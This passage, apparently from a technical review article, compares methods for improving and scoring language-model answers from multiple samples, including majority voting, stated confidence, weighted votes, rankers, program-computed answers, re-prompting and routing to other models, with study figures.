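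Mehta attributes the small gains from voting to systematic errors, because an early wrong step can commit an agent to a wrong path. The number of runs matters too. With ten runs, the gain rose to 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude, though Gemini still didn't improve. Mehta contrasts the agents' results with the gains of 5 to 17 points in the original work on majority voting, but that work used 40 samples per question.

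Abstaining when answers disagree does not prevent errors that an agent makes consistently. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent used at most two sequences of actions across its runs and its majority answer was wrong. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 88.1% to 90.2%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 55% to 48%.

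Three runs cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question. The unanimity rule needs no labelled questions, and Mehta found that it did about as well as a threshold chosen on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest. But users still need labelled questions to learn how accurate the remaining answers are.

### Adding the model's stated confidence

A model can also rate its certainty, for example from 0 to 100, at the end of each response. These ratings can distinguish between questions with the same level of agreement. Del and colleagues averaged the ratings from the samples that gave the leading answer, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, and then averaged it with the share of samples that gave that answer.

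Suppose a model is sampled twice on each question. On the first two questions the samples agree, with an average confidence of 0.95 on the first and 0.60 on the second. The agreement share is 1.0 for both, but the combined scores are 0.975 and 0.80. A third question, with a split vote and a confidence of 0.90 in the answer returned, scores 0.70. With only two samples, the agreement share can take only two values, so adding confidence makes a large difference.

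The experiment used three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC in each field:

| Field | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Confidence, 1 sample | Confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
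| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In every field, two samples with both signals ranked answers better than eight samples with either signal alone. This saves a lot of computation with reasoning models, whose responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Any mix that gave both signals some weight ranked answers about as well as an equal mix.

Across the three mathematics tests, the combined score beat stated confidence on average, but nearly all of that advantage came from AIME, which had only 60 questions. On the two large tests, GSM8K and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples scored 0.777 and 0.855, while stated confidence alone from eight samples scored 0.775 and 0.849. The combined score's advantage over agreement alone is better supported because it came from the two large tests.

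The two signals overlapped least with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them also helped most. Del and colleagues tried a separate pass in which the model read its finished reasoning and rated it. This improved AUROC by less than 0.02 over asking for a number with the answer, so the extra pass was hardly worth the added computation.

Mehta found no benefit from combining agreement with stated confidence. On 100 HotpotQA questions with five runs each, GPT-5's AUROC was 0.734 for agreement, 0.547 for stated confidence and 0.727 for the combination. Results for Claude and Llama were similar, and for Llama the combination was clearly worse than agreement alone (0.701 against 0.739). Mehta asked for the confidence rating in a separate call after each run, while Del and colleagues asked for it in the same response as the answer. The models and tasks also differed. Mehta fitted the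 combination on about 80 questions at a time, few of which had wrong answers, so it could easily have picked up noise.

Stated confidence can also be hard to collect. Ding prompted gpt-4.1-mini for it and got usable ratings on 39 of 50 GPQA Diamond questions but only 3 of 50 AIME questions. On GPQA, stated confidence had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for agreement, although the margins of error were wide. Users should therefore test stated confidence on their own model and questions before relying on it. If they plan to use it only to sort the split questions, they should compute its AUROC on those questions alone, because the figures above also include the unanimous ones.

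### Weighting the votes

A user can use the combined score to decide on which questions to trust the model, but the score doesn't change the leading answer. A weighted vote can change it, because responses with higher confidence count for more. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each response in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is the response's confidence and T controls how much the confidence matters.

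Suppose three samples answer B with a confidence of 0.5 each, and two answer A with 0.9 each. A plain vote returns B. With T at 0.5, the total weights are 12.1 for A and 8.2 for B, so A wins. With T at 2, they are 3.1 for A and 3.9 for B, so B wins. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and type of confidence, using a tenth of the questions.

The best confidence score tested was P(True). The model rates its response as 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it assigned to 1. The rating adds about 20 tokens of prompt and one generated token per response, and it requires access to token probabilities. Across nine models and four benchmarks, P(True) raised accuracy by an average of 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten. These are relative changes, so a model with 70% accuracy would gain about 1.1 and 0.8 points, respectively.

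A plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match a weighted vote with ten, so weighting reduced the number of samples needed by 46%. This reduction and the 1.1% gain in accuracy are the same result measured in different ways. By ten samples, the accuracy of a plain vote rises so slowly that matching even a small improvement takes many more samples.

A confidence score that works well for deciding when to abstain can be useless for weighting votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If every response to an easy question has a confidence of 0.95 and every response to a hard one has 0.05, the score is perfectly calibrated. But all the responses to any one question then have the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as an unweighted one.

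Weighted voting needs a score that separates right from wrong responses to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this by pairing one right and one wrong response to each question. The right response had the higher P(True) in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 56.1% for a stated confidence from 0 to 100. A plain rating of 0 or 1 was the best-calibrated score in the study, but its figure was only 52.2% and it improved voting the least.

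Weights should matter most when the vote is close, since they can't overturn a large majority unless they are extreme. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* found this pattern in four models that answer questions about recordings. It used 16 responses per question and weighted each by the average probability of its tokens. Compared with a plain vote, three weighting methods gained 2.1 to 2.8 points on questions with an agreement share below 0.5 and 1.2 to 2.4 points on those between 0.5 and 0.75. Above 0.75, the difference was negligible.

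The audio study may overstate these gains. Two of the three methods have a setting that was chosen by trying values from 0 to 4, and the paper doesn't mention using separate questions for this. If the test questions were used, the chosen values would look better than they are. The third method has no such setting and still gained, so tuning can't explain the whole effect. The 16 responses were also each sampled at a different temperature. Responses at low temperatures contain more probable tokens, so the weights may have favoured those responses. In that case, sampling at a lower temperature might achieve part of the gain without weights.

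### Why one large test found no gain from weighting

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Six methods used one signal each, such as the model's token probabilities or the length of its response, and the seventh combined all six signals. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement over a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

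The weighted vote matched the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Weighting rarely changed the outcome, which is the main difference from the other two studies.

One reason is probably that fewer votes were close. Four of Althoubi's eight models reason at length before answering, and such models tend to be right more often and to repeat the same wrong answer when they err. The gains in the audio study, by contrast, are for groups of questions with low agreement. A gain of 2.5 points on a fifth of the questions would raise overall accuracy by only half a point.

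P(True) values for different responses tend to be close together, so using them as weights changes few votes unless a low T exaggerates the differences. Without that adjustment, the saving that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured fell from 46% to 32%. Agreement itself, one of Althoubi's six signals, can't overturn a lead when used as a weight, because it adds either the same weight to every response or more weight to the answer already ahead. Weighting by agreement accounts for 40 of the 280 comparisons.

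The tests were also too small to detect gains of the size that Taubenfeld and colleagues reported. Althoubi's benchmarks have 83 to 500 questions each. If weighting changes the outcome on 1.5% of 500 questions, that is seven or eight questions. Even if all eight were improvements, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.008, and the correction for 280 comparisons requires about 0.0002. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence against a small gain. The total over all comparisons is more informative, and it suggests a gain too small to matter for these models.

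Higher confidence can even count against an answer. In Althoubi's fitted combined score, a higher probability for the answer's tokens raised the score of a response from Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, but lowered it with reasoning on. The combined score predicted correctness no better than agreement alone on the four benchmarks Althoubi hadn't used to fit it. Before adopting weights, a user should count how many vote outcomes the weights change on labelled questions, and how many of those changes are improvements.

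### Training a ranker to choose among the answers

A program can also learn from labelled questions how to choose among the sampled answers. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model on five features of each candidate answer: its length, its votes relative to the leader's, how close its meaning was to the average of all the answers, how well its reasoning steps fitted together, and how many steps its supporting responses had in common.

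With 99 samples per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ranker was more accurate than a plain vote by 6.8% on PopQA (questions about often obscure people and things), 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. These are again relative gains, equal to about two percentage points on each test. On PopQA, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote was with 99.

Choosing is hard because a wrong answer can lead on more than one measure. When asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, one of their questions, the model answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times. King was also closer to the average meaning. The count treated one vote for "Steven King" as a separate answer, so more careful merging might have improved the plain vote overall, and part of the ranker's advantage may come from recognising similar answers.

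The ranker should be trained on questions similar to those it will be used on. On MATH-500, its average accuracy was 59.8% after training on mathematics, but 52.4% after training on PopQA and 49.9% after training on HotpotQA. It transferred much better between PopQA and HotpotQA, the two sets of factual questions, losing at most 1.5 points.

### Replacing the vote with a computed answer

Weighted votes and rankers can only choose an answer that the model has already given. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often the right answer is missing from the samples. They drew 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models on each of 150 competition mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared at least once in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples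 only 43% of the time (interval 32% to 56%), so even a perfect choice among the sampled answers would have failed in more than half of those cases.

Ma and Zhang then generated eight more responses by various methods and replaced the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one, testing minimums of five, six, seven and eight. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue, and a change from right to wrong a regression. The change in accuracy is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of questions. Counting both shows whether a method is harmless or spoils almost as many answers as it corrects.

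Eight more ordinary responses from the same model rarely changed the result. When five matching responses were required, they replaced 1% of the votes and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. When seven or eight were required, they replaced none. This is expected, since the extra responses come from the same answer distribution.

Results were better when the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, for example by trying every possibility, and a computer ran them. Requiring at least five matching outputs produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six produced 2.6 rescues and no regressions, a net gain of 2.6 points (interval 1.0 to 4.4). Requiring all eight to match reduced the gain to 1.7 points, and the replacements then came from only eight different questions.

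The programs were also less likely to repeat the original mistake. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight ordinary responses gave the same wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 11% for the programs. Some of that difference arises because programs often failed to produce a usable answer. In about a quarter of all cases, fewer than six of the eight programs produced one. A vote over programs alone would therefore leave many questions unanswered, so it makes sense to keep the original vote as a fallback.

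To test whether running the programs mattered, Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b predict the outputs of its own programs instead. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predicted outputs never replaced an answer. This suggests that running the programs contributes something the model can't supply by reasoning alone, but the replacements came from only five questions. Even a program that runs can give a wrong answer, since the model may have misunderstood the problem.

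The method requires eight more responses per question and up to a minute of computing time for each program. A user can run it only when the vote is split, but it suits only questions that a program can solve.

An alternative for other subjects is to show the model its own competing answers. Ma and Zhang tried this on GPQA Diamond with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, R1-8B. They sampled up to 64 responses and kept the 353 of 792 votes whose agreement share was still below 0.8. The model then solved each question again with the leading answers in view. In 13 cases the new solutions unanimously favoured a different answer, and that answer was always right. The method seems safe but helped with fewer than 4% of the split votes.

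### Asking again with a different prompt

Changing the prompt can get new information from the same model with less compute. Arana and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. If the answers disagreed, they asked the model again with an instruction to reason step by step, and used the new response instead of the majority answer. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%, while asking again on every question raised it to 100%. Asking again only after disagreement used about 738,000 tokens in total, 22% fewer than always asking again.

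The 92.3% figure is 480 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, which leaves 40 errors. The original votes had 40 unanimous errors, so the second attempt must have left every split question with the right answer. The votes were split on 99 questions. Asking again on 99 random questions instead would have raised accuracy to about 84%, even if every new answer was right. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to where the second prompt would help.

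But the comparison doesn't show that sampling and then asking again is a good strategy. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that the original prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so much of the improvement may come from the better prompt. On their figures, using that prompt from the start, once per question, would have got every answer right. Based on the difference in tokens between the two versions, this would have taken about 264,000 tokens, roughly a third of the number the targeted version used.

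The perfect score needs confirmation, because the same models had answered only 60% to 82% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A fair test would use step-by-step reasoning in the original samples too, and check whether asking the split questions again still helps.

### Using another model

Another model can supply answers that the first one never gives. In a further experiment by Ma and Zhang, eight responses from a helper model could replace the first model's vote under the same rule. The table shows the results when five of the eight had to agree and the helper was the more accurate model:

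| First model | Helper | First model alone, 16 samples | Combined | Helper alone, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | 69.6% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| R1-8B | Qwen3-30B | 69.6% | 83.6% | 84.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

Adding Qwen3-30B's eight responses to R1-8B's 16 raised accuracy by 14 points over R1-8B alone. A vote over Qwen's eight responses was just as accurate, so including R1-8B's responses did not improve the result. The third pair may have benefited from combining two models of similar accuracy. Its advantage over Qwen alone was 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 4.7.

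Requiring more agreement from a better helper lowered accuracy. When all eight responses had to agree, R1-8B and Qwen together were 13.6 points less accurate than Qwen's eight responses alone, because the stricter rule kept more of the weaker model's mistakes. A strict rule protects right answers only by leaving most answers unchanged, so it is a poor choice if the helper is usually the better model.

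A stronger model can also choose among the first model's answers. Ma and Zhang gave the five leading answers from R1-8B to the larger gpt-oss-120b. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on another. To be worthwhile, this method would also have to be more accurate than having the stronger model answer the questions itself, since it has to work on each problem either way.

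To save money, a system can send only the split questions to a larger model. Ding simulated this with three OpenAI models, passing low-agreement questions from gpt-4.1-nano to gpt-4.1-mini and then to gpt-4.1. The best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% when questions were passed on at random. Using gpt-4.1-mini for every question reached 40%. Ding labels these results as GPQA Diamond, but they are close to the models' averages over GPQA and AIME.

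The routing failed because the largest model wasn't the most accurate. On its own, gpt-4.1 was right 33% of the time, so passing the hardest questions from gpt-4.1-mini to gpt-4.1 tended to replace better answers with worse ones. Agreement gave some information about which questions to pass on, but not enough to make up for gpt-4.1's worse answers. Even a perfect router, which always chose a model with the right answer if there was one, would have reached only 44%.
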